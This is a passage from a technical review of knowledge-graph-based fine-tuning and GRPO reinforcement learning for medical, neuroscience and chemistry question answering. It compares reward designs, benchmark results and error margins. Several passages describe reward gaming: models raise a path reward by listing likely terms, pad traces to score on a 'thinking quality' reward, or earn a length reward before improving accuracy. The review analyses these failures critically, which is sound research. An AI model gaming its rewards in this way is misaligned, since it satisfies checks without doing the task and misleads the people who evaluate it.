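Some of the improvement transfers, but the gain is far smaller than on ICD-Bench. The ranking of models also changes. QwQ-Med-3 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions from the graph it was trained on, but on MedQA, an ordinary licensing exam, it scored below the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, even with voting. Flash, the cheap model that wrote the training questions, scored 87.51% on MedQA in results that Dedhia and colleagues reproduce.

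### Explaining existing questions

MedReason, which wrote traces for existing exam questions instead of generating new ones, has a fairer test in this respect, because none of its test questions came from the graph. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned several models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on their 32,682 traces, for three passes. They also trained two of these models on roughly 20,000 traces that GPT-4o had written without a graph for HuatuoGPT-o1. Averaged over eight medical test scores:

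| Model | Before fine-tuning | Traces without a graph | MedReason traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8% | 49.9% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.1% | 42.1% | 44.7% |

Fine-tuning on the graph-guided traces gave higher average scores than fine-tuning on traces written without a graph, by 1.3 points for Llama and 2.6 for Mistral. On MedQA, however, both models did better with the traces written without a graph (70.2% against 68.4% for Llama). The largest difference, 9.7 points for Mistral, was on the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam, which has only about 100 questions. Without that test, Mistral's average advantage falls to 1.6 points.

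Besides using a graph, MedReason is about 60% larger than the other set and draws its questions from a different mix of sources, including 666 questions from MedXpert, which also supplied one of the tests. The extra questions could account for a gap of one or two points. However, GPT-4o wrote both sets of traces, so this is the closest available comparison between training with and without a graph.

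Models that could already reason also improved. DeepSeek's distilled 8B model rose from 25.5% to 33.3% on the harder clinical tests and from 58.0% to 61.5% on the common ones. The best model, MedReason-8B, started from HuatuoGPT-o1, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raised its average over six scores by only 1.4 points, to 57.3%, and lowered its score on MedQA, a licensing-exam benchmark, from 72.6% to 71.8%. QwQ's licensing-exam score also fell slightly after fine-tuning on graph-based traces, while its other scores improved.

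A related system, KG-SFT, does more to check the explanations. *Knowledge Graph Finetuning Enhances Knowledge Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) starts from question-answer pairs and a knowledge graph, which is the UMLS in the medical experiments. A program looks up the entities in a question, its options and its answer, and collects nearby triples and the paths between entities. It ranks these with HITS, an algorithm for finding important web pages by their links, and gives the top ten to a language model, which drafts the explanation. A smaller model then compares each sentence with the triples. If it finds contradictions in more than 30% of the sentences, the first model rewrites the explanation.

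The check can be wrong. In the published example, the smaller model flags the sentence "Weight gain, on the other hand, is only associated with appetite" as conflicting with the triple (appetite, may cause, weight gain), although the two largely agree. Chen and colleagues nevertheless report that, when training data was scarce, accuracy rose by 8.7% on average, and by up to 18.1%, compared with fine-tuning on questions and answers alone. The improvement therefore includes any gain from training on explanations, whether or not they are based on a graph.

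### KARMA: training on the entities

*KARMA* (Choi, Jeong and Park, 2026) uses fixed templates to try to train a model on graph paths without a stronger model writing the text. A program chooses a start entity, an end entity and a fixed sequence of relations, then finds every path that fits. With diabetes and anaemia as the ends, a template might read "Diabetes can lead to ___, which can lead to ___, which can lead to anaemia". One path fills the two slots with kidney disease and low erythropoietin, and another fills them with nerve damage and poor appetite, while all the other words stay the same.

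The program picks four such paths and marks the one with the highest score as preferred. To score a path, it counts how often each entity in the path's slots recurs among all the paths between the same two ends, then adds up the counts. The score does not measure which path is medically best, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee correctness and that a rejected path may be valid.

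Ordinary fine-tuning suits this kind of text badly. Most of each sentence is template, so most of the loss comes from words that repeat thousands of times. KARMA instead splits the loss into three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}$$

The first part compares entities slot by slot. For a preferred entity $e^{(1)}$ and a rejected entity $e^{(k)}$ in the same slot, it is

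$$\left(r(e^{(1)}) - r(e^{(k)}) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Here $r(e)$ is how much the log-probability of the entity, averaged over its tokens, has risen since training began. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target gap is 5, so the preferred entity's probability per token should grow by a factor about 148 times the rejected one's. The anchor part makes the preferred entity likely in absolute terms, since the gap alone could come from making the rejected entity very unlikely. The template part keeps the sentence around the slots fluent and has the smallest weight.

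Choi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, on a million examples in each of three fields. Plain fine-tuning on the preferred sentences made the model worse on eight of eleven tests, and its MedQA score fell from 36.2% to 27.3%. When trained on the same data with the KARMA loss, it scored higher than the original model on ten of the eleven tests and reached 54.1% on MedQA. When the program picked paths at random, the average over five biomedical tests was 42.8% instead of 59.3%.

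On MMLU's computer science questions, most of KARMA's recovery came from learning by comparing preferred and rejected texts, and its focus on the slots added about one point over the best alternative. Plain fine-tuning scored 45.1%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that also learns from preferred and rejected texts but compares whole sequences, scored 65.1%. A DPO variant with finer control over individual tokens scored 68.9%, and KARMA scored 70.1%.

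The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Wu and colleagues tested the same Qwen model without training and got 57.0% on MedQA and 72.7% on PubMedQA, higher than the 54.1% and 52.2% that KARMA's model scored after training. Choi and colleagues allowed only 512 tokens per response, which may have cut the original model off before it reached an answer. If so, part of the apparent gain comes from the model learning to answer within the limit. They also chose the loss weights by comparing scores on three of the biomedical tests they report, although they kept the same weights for computer science and chemistry.

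The graphs for those two fields link research papers by citation, so a path records that one paper cites another, which cites or is cited by a third. Such a path is hardly a line of reasoning about chemistry, yet the model's score on MMLU chemistry rose from 50.0% to 63.0%. Either citation paths teach more chemistry than expected, or much of the gain has little to do with reasoning along a path.

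### Graph or teacher

In most of these experiments, a stronger model wrote the training text, so the student could have improved by imitating the stronger model (distillation). Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 26 million tokens of training traces for QwQ-Med-3, more than 500 for each triple in the underlying paths.

Llama gained 4.1 points from fine-tuning on traces that GPT-4o wrote without a graph, compared with 5.4 from MedReason's traces, and Mistral gained 6.0 compared with 8.6. Taken at face value, these results suggest that roughly 70–76% of the gain was available without a graph. But the two sets of traces also differed in size and source, so the true share could be higher or lower.

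The comparison of path lengths is the best evidence that the graph contributed to the gains. Gemini wrote the traces for all four training sets in that comparison, so a strong teacher alone cannot explain why longer and more varied paths helped. The paths affected at least which questions the model trained on. They may also have improved the traces, but the two effects can't be separated because the experiment changes the questions and traces together.

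A direct test would keep the 24,000 questions fixed and have Gemini write three traces for each: one with the path in its prompt, one with only the correct answer, and one with a path from an unrelated question. If the first set trained a better model than the second, the path would have improved the traces. The third set would show whether Gemini uses the path or explains the answer from memory. The test should keep only questions whose traces pass the same checks in all three versions, because otherwise the sets would again contain different questions. A fourth set, in which Gemini writes traces for ordinary exam questions without a graph, would show whether the graph is a better source of questions than existing exams. All four models should then take outside exams such as MedQA, whose questions came from neither the graph nor Gemini.

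## Rewarding a model for naming the facts on a path

Kansal and Jha follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They made 24,660 medical questions with Dedhia and colleagues' pipeline. They fine-tuned Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 19,660 of the questions and kept the other 5,000 for reinforcement learning.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

A reward means little on its own, because 0.5 may be a poor score on an easy question and an excellent one on a hard question. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, handles this by training a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), needs no second network because it compares several attempts at the same question:

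1. The model writes $G$ attempts. DeepSeek used 64.
2. A program or a scoring model gives each attempt a reward $r_i$.
3. Subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread, gives the attempt's advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. Training makes every token of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

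Two safeguards slow the changes. Once training has moved a token's probability by more than a set fraction, moving it further in the same direction brings no added benefit. A separate penalty grows as the model's predictions drift from those of a frozen earlier copy.

If all attempts at a question get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. With an answer-only reward, this happens whenever the attempts are all right or all wrong.

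### The path-alignment reward

Kansal and Jha add a reward for the answer to a reward for the path. A right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one −1. The path reward is

$$R_{\text{path}}=\min(1.2\,c+0.3\,b,\;1.5)\times\varphi$$

where $c$ is the coverage, $b$ is 1 if the trace contains at least two path tokens and 0 otherwise, and $\varphi$ is a factor that shrinks the reward for repetitive text. Coverage is the share of the tokens in the path's entity names that also occur in the trace. The examples below treat each word as one token and assume no repetition.

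For the path from diabetes mellitus through kidney disease to anaemia, the program checks for five words: diabetes, mellitus, kidney, disease and anaemia. Suppose the model writes "Long-standing diabetes often causes kidney disease, which can lead to anaemia" and picks the right option. The trace contains four of the five words, so the path reward is 1.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.26, and the correct answer adds 0.1 for a total of 1.36. Leaving out "mellitus" lowers the reward by 0.24, although the word would add nothing to the reasoning.

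A trace that gives metformin and low vitamin B12 as the cause contains only two terms from the path, "diabetes" and "anaemia", but still gets a path reward of 0.78. The model can include both words without reasoning if the question mentions diabetes and one of the options is anaemia.

| Path words in the trace | Total with a right answer | Total with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | −1.00 |
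| two of five | 0.88 | −0.22 |
| four of five | 1.36 | 0.26 |
| all five | 1.60 | 0.50 |

A wrong answer with full coverage therefore scores 0.5, more than the 0.1 for a right answer with no coverage. This can happen because models often discuss every option before choosing. One trace can name everything on the path and then pick the wrong letter, while another picks the right option, worded as "low haemoglobin", without using any of the five path words. Wrong answers should rarely outscore right ones, though, because a right answer is worth 1.1 more. Once the right trace contains two path words, a wrong trace can make up that difference only if the path has more than 24 different words.

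Kansal and Jha describe the two-token condition as a constraint that requires two distinct entities. In the formula it is only a bonus, and a response could earn it by naming just "kidney disease", a single entity with two tokens. The cap of 1.5 never takes effect, because full coverage gives 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5.

The lopsided answer reward follows *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025). That paper found that rewarding right answers improves a model's first attempt but makes its attempts less varied. Penalising wrong answers shifts probability to other responses the model could give, so the paper recommends weighting penalties more heavily than rewards.

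### What a group of two does to the numbers

Kansal and Jha sample only two attempts per question to save memory. That may be enough when the reward depends only on the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of two attempts matched or beat groups of sixteen on most reasoning tests.

With two attempts, however, normalising removes all information about the size of the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are $a$ and $b$, with $a$ larger, each lies $(a-b)/2$ from the average, and the standard deviation is $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. Dividing gives advantages of +0.71 and −0.71, whatever the rewards were. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewards of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 2 all produce this pair. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) uses a slightly different definition of the standard deviation, which gives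 +1 and −1 for rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. Adding two worse attempts to that group shrinks the gap between the original two advantages from 2.0 to about 0.89.

In a group of two, then, only the ranking of the answers affects the update. A right answer almost always ranks above a wrong one, whatever path words each contains. When both are right or both are wrong, the path words decide the ranking, and the update is as strong as for a right answer against a wrong one. Training therefore pushes the model towards "diabetes mellitus" over "diabetes" as strongly as towards the correct option.

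Ties are common. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, at most 42% of its pairs can contain one right and one wrong answer, so at least 58% are tied. An answer-only reward provides no training signal for tied pairs. The path reward provides one for most of them, which could be an advantage, but that signal depends on which words appear in the trace.

Normalising also removes the effect of the lopsided answer reward. The rewards for a right and a wrong answer are 1.1 apart in the penalised version (0.1 and −1) and 1.0 apart in an ordinary one (1 and 0), but normalising turns both pairs into ±0.71. Two wrong answers with equal path rewards get no penalty, since neither is worse than the average.

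Liu and colleagues propose normalising each reward separately and then adding the results. An attempt that beats the other on both the answer and the path would then get +1.41. If one attempt had the right answer and the other had the path words, the two rewards would cancel out. They tested the method on tool use, mathematics and programming, where it mostly improved on ordinary GRPO. In the tool-use test, they also tried only leaving out the division by the standard deviation. The model then never learned the required output format, whereas ordinary GRPO got the format right 76% of the time.

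### Paying for the path only when the answer is right

In their neuroscience work, Stephen and Jha set the path reward to zero whenever the answer is wrong. They also changed the amounts. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the path reward is

$$R_{\text{path}}=\min\big((0.8\,c+0.3\,b)\times\varphi,\;0.8\big)$$

The cap does take effect here. A trace without repetition reaches the maximum at 62.5% coverage, so naming four words on the diabetes path gets the same reward as naming five. Stephen and Jha chose the cap to keep the answer more important than the path words. Before a separate deduction for length, a right answer now scores between 1.0 and 1.8, and a wrong one scores −1 however many path words its trace contains.

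Fonseka and Jha kept the original amounts and added the same condition. In their version, the score for a wrong answer with full coverage drops from 0.5 to −1, and the scores for right answers don't change.

The condition stops a wrong answer from outscoring a right one, but this rarely happened anyway, so in groups of two it mainly affects pairs in which both answers are wrong. Training would otherwise favour the wrong attempt with more path words, but under the condition both attempts score −1 and the model learns nothing from them. It is unclear whether this helps. A trace that goes from diabetes to kidney disease and then picks the wrong blood disorder is arguably better than one that starts with the wrong organ, and the condition scores them the same.

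Fonseka and Jha credit Stephen and Jha with showing that the condition makes training more stable. Stephen and Jha argue for the condition but do not compare training with and without it. Their printed algorithm omits it and adds the path reward to every attempt. With their reward values, this could not have made a wrong answer outscore a right one, because the path reward of 0.8 is much less than the difference of 2 between the rewards for right and wrong answers. It would still have changed how training treated wrong answers.

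The nearest test comes from mathematics. Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for right answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens, then tried giving the length reward only when the answer was right. With GRPO, this change raised accuracy on the AIME, a hard school competition, from 50.2% to 53.3%. Accuracy stayed the same on one other test and fell by about a point on the remaining three. When they normalised the two rewards separately, the same change improved accuracy on three of the five tests and lowered it slightly on one. Making an easy reward depend on a harder one can evidently help, but the benefit depends on the rest of the training method.

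### What each reward contributed

Kansal and Jha compared the rewards on the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Every run in the table except the first started from a model fine-tuned on 19,660 questions and used the remaining 5,000 for reinforcement learning. The scores are for ICD-Bench, whose 3,675 questions come from the same graph as the training data.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning alone) | 70.86% |
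| Path only | 79.29% |
| Ordinary answer reward only | 79.46% |
| Penalised answer reward only | 79.54% |
| Path and ordinary answer reward | 68.03% |
| Path and penalised answer reward | 82.20% |
| Path, ordinary answer, similarity and thinking quality | 55.21% |

The best combination beats fine-tuning alone by 11.34 points, but the penalised answer reward gives 8.68 of those points without using the graph. The path reward adds the other 2.66 points, or about 98 questions. This is the only direct evidence from the three Princeton papers that the path reward improves on rewarding answers alone. Kansal and Jha also trained a 14-billion-parameter model, which rose from 75.95% to 83.62% with reinforcement learning, but they report no answer-only run at that size. Neither Stephen and Jha nor Fonseka and Jha report an answer-only run, so the path reward may have contributed little or nothing to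 their gains from reinforcement learning.

A difference of 98 questions is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, but luck in training is harder to rule out. The two answer-only rewards should lead to identical updates in groups of two, and they scored within 0.1 points of each other. By the same arithmetic, it should hardly matter which of them is combined with the path reward, because the choice changes the ranking of a right and a wrong attempt only if the wrong one's path reward is between 1.0 and 1.1 higher. Yet the two combinations scored 68.03% and 82.20%.

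Kansal and Jha say this happens because the path reward and stronger penalties reinforce each other, and that the ordinary answer reward can be unstable when combined with the path reward. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their published settings, in which the penalties are not really stronger. Perhaps one run went badly by chance, or the runs differed in some other setting. A copying error is also possible, because 68.03% appears in another of their tables for a different reward. If chance can move a score by 14 points, a gain of 2.66 points from single runs is weak evidence. Repeating each run several times with different random seeds would settle most of these questions.

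The path-only result is also surprising, because this reward does not check the answer, yet it improved accuracy by 8.43 points, nearly as much as rewarding answers did. Kansal and Jha conclude that the graph alone can guide a model towards better reasoning. One reason may be that the path usually ends at the right answer, so the reward favours traces that name it. The three rewards, each used alone, also gave results within 0.25 points of each other, which hints at a shared cause, such as learning to finish within the limit of 1,792 tokens. A run with random rewards would show how much of the improvement does not depend on what is rewarded.

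The worst run added two rewards. One measured the words that the model's trace shared with Gemini's trace for the same question, as a fraction of all the distinct words in either. The other was meant to measure the quality of thinking. Half of that score depended on the trace being longer than 20 characters, 30% on words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20% on numbered lists. A model can raise this score without thinking any better, and Kansal and Jha report that it often did so by producing useless chains of text. In a group of two right answers, a numbered list may decide which one training favours. The resulting model scored 55.21%, below even the original Qwen3's 64.98%.

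The result also depends heavily on how much of the model is trained. When Kansal and Jha limited reinforcement learning to LoRA's small added matrices instead of updating all the weights, accuracy was 66.75%, about four points below fine-tuning alone.

### Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning

Kansal and Jha also applied GRPO directly to the original 8B model, without fine-tuning it first. They rewarded correct answers in every run and added the path or similarity reward in some.

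| Questions | Answer only | Answer and path | Answer and similarity | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.36% | 67.51% | 68.03% | 12 hours |
| 10,000 | 67.56% | 64.24% | 65.74% | 24 hours |
| 24,660 | 70.18% | 68.41% | 65.77% | 65 hours |

Fine-tuning alone reached 70.86%. All of these runs scored lower, although the best came within 0.7 points. Using more questions did not reliably help. With the answer-only reward, nearly five times as many questions raised the score by less than a point, so Kansal and Jha used only 5,000 in their final method.

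The path reward lowered accuracy at all three sizes, by 1.8 to 3.3 points. Counting the 68.03% run after fine-tuning, adding the path reward to an answer reward lowered accuracy in four comparisons and raised it in one. Kansal and Jha's explanation is that a model must know the facts of a field before it can learn to combine them. A model that has never connected diabetes with kidney disease will rarely write a trace that does, so the reward has little to reinforce. This would explain a small benefit from the path reward, but not a consistent loss. Without fine-tuning on Gemini's traces, it may also be easier for the model to add likely terms than to reason with them.

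Stephen and Jha give two other reasons for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, though they did not test reinforcement learning alone. They estimate that their original model would get 15–20% of two-hop questions wrong and receive no path reward for those. They call the resulting signal sparse, but 80–85% of attempts would still qualify for that reward. They argue more convincingly that the scoring program would have to search messy text if the model had not learned to put its trace between the expected markers.

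### Whether this is process supervision

On their project page, Kansal and Jha call every graph path a "ground-truth process supervision signal". The path reward is a process reward in the broad sense, because it depends on the reasoning before the answer. But it differs from the step-by-step marking in Lightman and colleagues' mathematics experiments in what the program checks and how the score reaches the model.

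The program checks only words. The path words come from the entities, and Fonseka and Jha specify that they use the head and tail of each triple, so the relations drop out. Because the program compares two sets of words, their order makes no difference. All of these would earn the full path reward of 1.5 for the diabetes example:

- "Diabetes mellitus leads to kidney disease, which causes anaemia."
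- "Anaemia causes kidney disease, which leads to diabetes mellitus."
- "Diabetes mellitus, kidney disease and anaemia are unrelated."

The algorithm described in the paper is stricter. It extracts triples from the trace and verifies them against the path, which would reject the reversed chain and the denial. This check would need to recognise relations in ordinary prose, but the published formula has no term for relations. According to the project page, "we just compare tokens".

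Stephen and Jha found errors in their trained model that this scoring would not discourage. The model sometimes named the right entities but gave the wrong relation, such as saying that one thing inhibits another when it only modulates it. The wrong relation earns the same path reward as the right one. The model also confused similar entities, such as the ventral and dorsal striatum, two parts of the same brain region. Naming the wrong part would still earn credit for the word "striatum". Stephen and Jha did not count how often these errors occurred, and overlapping relation names in their graph may also have caused some of them.

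Kansal and Jha give one reward to the whole response. GRPO then assigns the resulting advantage uniformly to all tokens, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes. If a trace goes correctly from diabetes to kidney disease but adds that insulin destroys red blood cells, training raises or lowers the probability of both statements together. *DeepSeekMath* distinguishes two ways of using GRPO. In outcome supervision, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage. In process supervision, a scoring model rates each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised ratings for its own step and all later ones, so different parts of a trace can get different advantages.

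GRPO can give a model credit for individual parts of a solution. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) bases this credit on how the model's confidence changes as it works through a mathematics problem, without an external reference such as a graph path. It reports higher average accuracy and shorter solutions than ordinary GRPO.

### The case that it still rewards composition

The best argument for the path reward is that it credits the model for naming intermediate entities, which the model usually has to supply itself. For example, the question may mention diabetes and the options may include anaemia, but neither may mention kidney disease, which links them. Kansal and Jha argue that a trace with the right intermediate entities has "demonstrably engaged with the right axiomatic steps". A reward based only on the final answer cannot distinguish such a trace from a lucky guess.

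Fine-tuning makes the argument more plausible, though "demonstrably" is too strong. A fine-tuned model writes coherent medical explanations, so when it mentions kidney disease in a case about diabetes and anaemia, it is probably explaining the connection. It would rarely produce the absurd sentences above. Counting words can therefore be a reasonable way to choose between two sensible traces, though it would be a poor test of arbitrary text. Kansal and Jha's main evidence is that reinforcement learning helped more on longer paths than on short ones, but that comparison lacks an answer-only run.

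Two published traces reach the right answer but stray far from the path. One comes from Kansal and Jha's 14B model. In the question, a 17-year-old girl with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, is struggling to eat enough during chemotherapy. The model must choose what doctors should consider before giving her something to improve her nutrition and build muscle. The path goes through brain tumours and the cancer drug hydroxycarbamide before reaching pregnancy and the steroid oxandrolone. The model correctly chooses the risk of birth defects from anabolic steroids, but its trace mentions neither brain tumours nor hydroxycarbamide. The trace also wrongly states that a 17-year-old is not yet of childbearing age.

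Leaving out hydroxycarbamide was sensible, because the patient is not taking it. In training, though, a trace that mentioned it would have received a higher path reward. When a path links medical facts that don't explain the answer, the reward encourages irrelevant detail.

Stephen and Jha say that a trace about mice with damaged movement control follows its path closely, identifying local interneurons, a type of nerve cell, and linking them to the cerebellum. But neither term appears in the trace. The model mostly eliminates the other options by noting which abilities are intact, which is a good way to answer a multiple-choice question but doesn't follow the path. They acknowledge that measuring how well traces match paths would require a systematic study.

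### Collecting words without reasoning

A model can also raise its path reward by writing more. Coverage never falls when a trace gets longer, so listing every plausible disease and drug improves the chance of including the path's words. The repetition penalty does little to prevent this because the listed terms are all different. Stephen and Jha describe this as a common failure and subtract up to 1 point from long responses. Kansal and Jha's similarity reward penalizes extra words because it divides by the number of words found in either text. However, it compares the trace with Gemini's writing instead of the path.

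Naming likely terms is probably easier than answering correctly, and models tend to learn the easier reward first. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the models earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while their accuracy fell at first. Lowering the weight of the length reward to three-quarters or half made little difference. A smaller path reward may therefore not stop a model from naming likely terms just to earn it.

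Rewarding path words only when the answer is right does not solve the problem either. When both attempts are right, the one with more path words still scores higher, so a model that answers well can keep adding terms. A stricter program could require words from neighbouring entities to appear in the same sentence, in the order of the path. That would catch simple lists of terms, but it would also penalise reasoning backwards from anaemia to its cause, as a doctor might. Checking what each sentence claims about the entities generally requires another language model as a judge, which takes more compute and can make mistakes.

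## Whether training on short paths carries over to longer ones

Kansal and Jha's main claim is that a model trained on short paths learns how to combine facts, and can then follow longer chains than any in its training. Suppose one training question covers obesity → diabetes → kidney disease, and another covers kidney disease → anaemia → breathlessness. To explain why obesity might eventually leave someone breathless, a model has to join the two chains, so memorising each one isn't enough.

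To test this, the researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on questions with one to three hops and tested it on ICD-Bench, which also has four- and five-hop questions. They compared fine-tuning on all the training questions with their full method, which keeps some of the questions for reinforcement learning. The full method scored 7.5 percentage points higher on four-hop questions and 11.1 points higher on five-hop questions, where it reached 89.33%, its best result at any length. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced, scored lower on five-hop questions, and their accuracy levelled off or fell as the paths got longer.

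### What 225 questions can show

ICD-Bench has only 225 five-hop questions, so 89.33% means 201 right answers. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.893\times(1-0.893)}{225}}\approx 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points either way. The 11.1-point gain amounts to 25 questions, with a margin of about 7 points. Leaving aside luck in training, reinforcement learning almost certainly helped on these questions.

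It is much less clear that training helped more on long paths than on short ones. Accuracy rose by 7.7 points across ICD-Bench. Without the four- and five-hop questions, the gain is about 7.4 points, almost the same as the 7.5 at four hops. Only the five-hop gain was noticeably larger. A 7.4-point gain there would have meant 17 more correct answers instead of 25, so the widening gap that Kansal and Jha call "a hallmark of genuine compositional learning" rests on about eight questions. An even gain at all lengths could still reflect better composition, since two-hop questions need some too, but it could equally mean that the model got better at this kind of exam.

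Another oddity is that the same model did best on the longest chains, even though every extra link is another chance to go wrong. It averaged about 83% on the shorter questions, and the 6-point difference is a little too large to attribute to chance. One possible reason is that many five-hop questions don't need all five hops. The question about the girl with Ewing's sarcoma, for example, can be answered just by knowing that anabolic steroids can cause birth defects. Selection may also play a part, because Dedhia and colleagues kept only the long paths that made sense.

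Neither reason explains why GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better on the long questions than on the short ones. Unlike them, the trained model may have learned which links this graph contains and which kinds of answer the question-writing model tends to mark as correct, which would help most when the path is unusual.

Kansal and Jha also sorted the questions by a difficulty rating from 1 to 5, and accuracy fell from 93.49% at level 1 to 56.75% at level 5. At level 5, fine-tuning alone reached 48.93%, and the original Qwen3 scored 19.94%, which is worse than guessing among four options. Accuracy drops as the difficulty rating rises but peaks on the longest paths, so the number of hops must be a poor measure of difficulty.

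### Neuroscience and chemistry

Stephen and Jha's neuroscience test has more long questions, with 1,000 at each length. They fine-tuned the same 14B model on one- and two-hop questions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 5,000 other two-hop questions.

| Model | Three hops | Four hops | Five hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 14B | 81.2% | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 88.7% | 88.3% | 84.8% |
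| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 90.7% | 89.9% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no special training | 86.9% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

Every model did worse on longer questions. Fine-tuning added 9.2 points on average, and reinforcement learning added another 2.2. Stephen and Jha point out that reinforcement learning helped most at five hops, where it added 3.2 points, compared with 2.0 at three. They conclude that path rewards give the model a separate ability to chain facts. But those two gains differ by only 12 questions in 1,000, and each has a margin of error of roughly 3 points. The average gain from reinforcement learning over all 3,000 questions is more reliable.

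They explain the decline with a simple model in which each step fails independently with the same probability $p$, so accuracy after $k$ steps is $(1-p)^k$. They estimate $p$ from only the drop between three hops and five, and get about 1.5% for their final model and 2.8% for Gemini. But a 1.5% failure rate would give 95.6% accuracy at three hops, and their model scored 90.7%.

Estimating per-step accuracy from the three-hop score of 90.7% instead predicts a five-hop score of $0.907^{5/3}$, or 85.0%, and the final model scored 88.0%. For the original Qwen3, the same calculation predicts 70.7% at five hops, and it scored 76.4%. Both models lost less accuracy on the longer questions than predicted, including the original Qwen3, which had never trained on the graph. Many of the five-hop questions probably take fewer than five steps to answer.

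The largest gain from reinforcement learning is in chemistry. For a Princeton senior thesis, *One Hop Closer to Chemistry Superintelligence*, Behl (2026) built a graph of 53,226 nodes and 90,470 links from ChEBI, a database that classifies chemicals of biological interest. Behl fine-tuned two models from the older Qwen2.5 family on 119,006 one- and two-hop questions and tested them on 13,499 three-hop questions. Fine-tuning raised the 7B model's accuracy from 38.8% to 52.1%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct answers and words from the path then raised it to 70.4%. The 14B model, which was only fine-tuned, rose from 42.8% to 57.0%.

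With so many test questions, the margin of error is under one point. The smaller model ended 13 points ahead of the larger one, so reinforcement learning evidently helped more here than doubling the model's size. Behl used the two rewards together, so the path reward's share of the 18.3-point gain is unknown. The step from training to test is also short. Behl listed every path of up to three hops in the graph, so both overlapping two-hop parts of a typical test path probably appeared in training.

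### Repairing single facts first

A model that has one fact wrong is liable to go wrong on every longer path that uses it. Fonseka and Jha therefore tried to correct the single facts before starting reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B only on one-hop questions, one for each triple in their gastroparesis and diabetes graphs, and wrote a second question for each triple as a check. The fine-tuned models answered 96.0–97.7% of these check questions correctly. A repair loop then dealt with the rest:

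1. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, reviews each wrong answer. If it finds the triple faulty, the program removes the triple. If it finds the question faulty, the pipeline writes a new one. Anything else counts as a missing fact.
2. The pipeline writes several new questions about each missing fact, and fine-tuning continues on those.
3. The model retakes the whole set of check questions. A fact that it has just started getting wrong receives three new training questions, a fact that it learned and then lost receives five, and one that has stayed wrong through two rounds of repair receives seven.
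4. After three failed repairs, another language model, Qwen3-32B, reviews the case. It can remove the triple as faulty, ask for a better question in some cases, or label the fact "valid but unlearnable" and remove it from the check.

The loop took nine or ten rounds and ended with 100% accuracy on the remaining questions, partly because it removes whatever the model fails to learn. Across the four models, it removed 129 facts that the reviewer considered valid. Counting those as wrong would still give final accuracies of 99.2–99.7%.

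Some of the "unlearnable" facts are simple, such as that slow colonic transit is found in the colon and that dyspepsia is found in the stomach. Qwen3 can almost certainly recall both, so the questions were more likely at fault. When the first reviewer had passed a question, the second checked only the triple, so a bad question could get through both reviews.

Fonseka and Jha then ran reinforcement learning from both the repaired and the unrepaired models, using about 5,500 questions for each. Roughly a quarter of the questions had one hop and the rest had two. They included one-hop questions because models trained only on two-hop questions in early trials had begun to forget single facts. They tested every version on 8,000 questions at each of three, four and five hops, which brings the margin of error below one point.

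The table gives accuracy in per cent on questions written from the path alone. "Context" marks models trained on questions written with context triples.

| Training | Gastroparesis: 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops | Diabetes: 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3) | 91.01 | 89.10 | 87.04 | 88.98 | 86.10 | 81.21 |
| Fine-tuned | 95.30 | 91.38 | 89.81 | 95.55 | 93.04 | 89.83 |
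| Fine-tuned, RL | 95.50 | 92.59 | 89.96 | 95.65 | 93.56 | 90.62 |
| Repaired | 96.23 | 92.38 | 90.85 | 96.74 | 94.10 | 91.49 |
| Repaired, RL | 97.90 | 94.33 | 92.50 | 98.91 | 96.51 | 92.80 |
| Context | 97.28 | 93.58 | 91.96 | 97.14 | 95.70 | 91.85 |
| Context, RL | 97.78 | 94.36 | 92.11 | 97.05 | 95.90 | 91.12 |
| Context, repaired | 97.39 | 93.67 | 92.08 | 97.43 | 95.91 | 92.94 |
| Context, repaired, RL | 98.88 | 95.56 | 94.19 | 98.96 | 97.54 | 94.05 |

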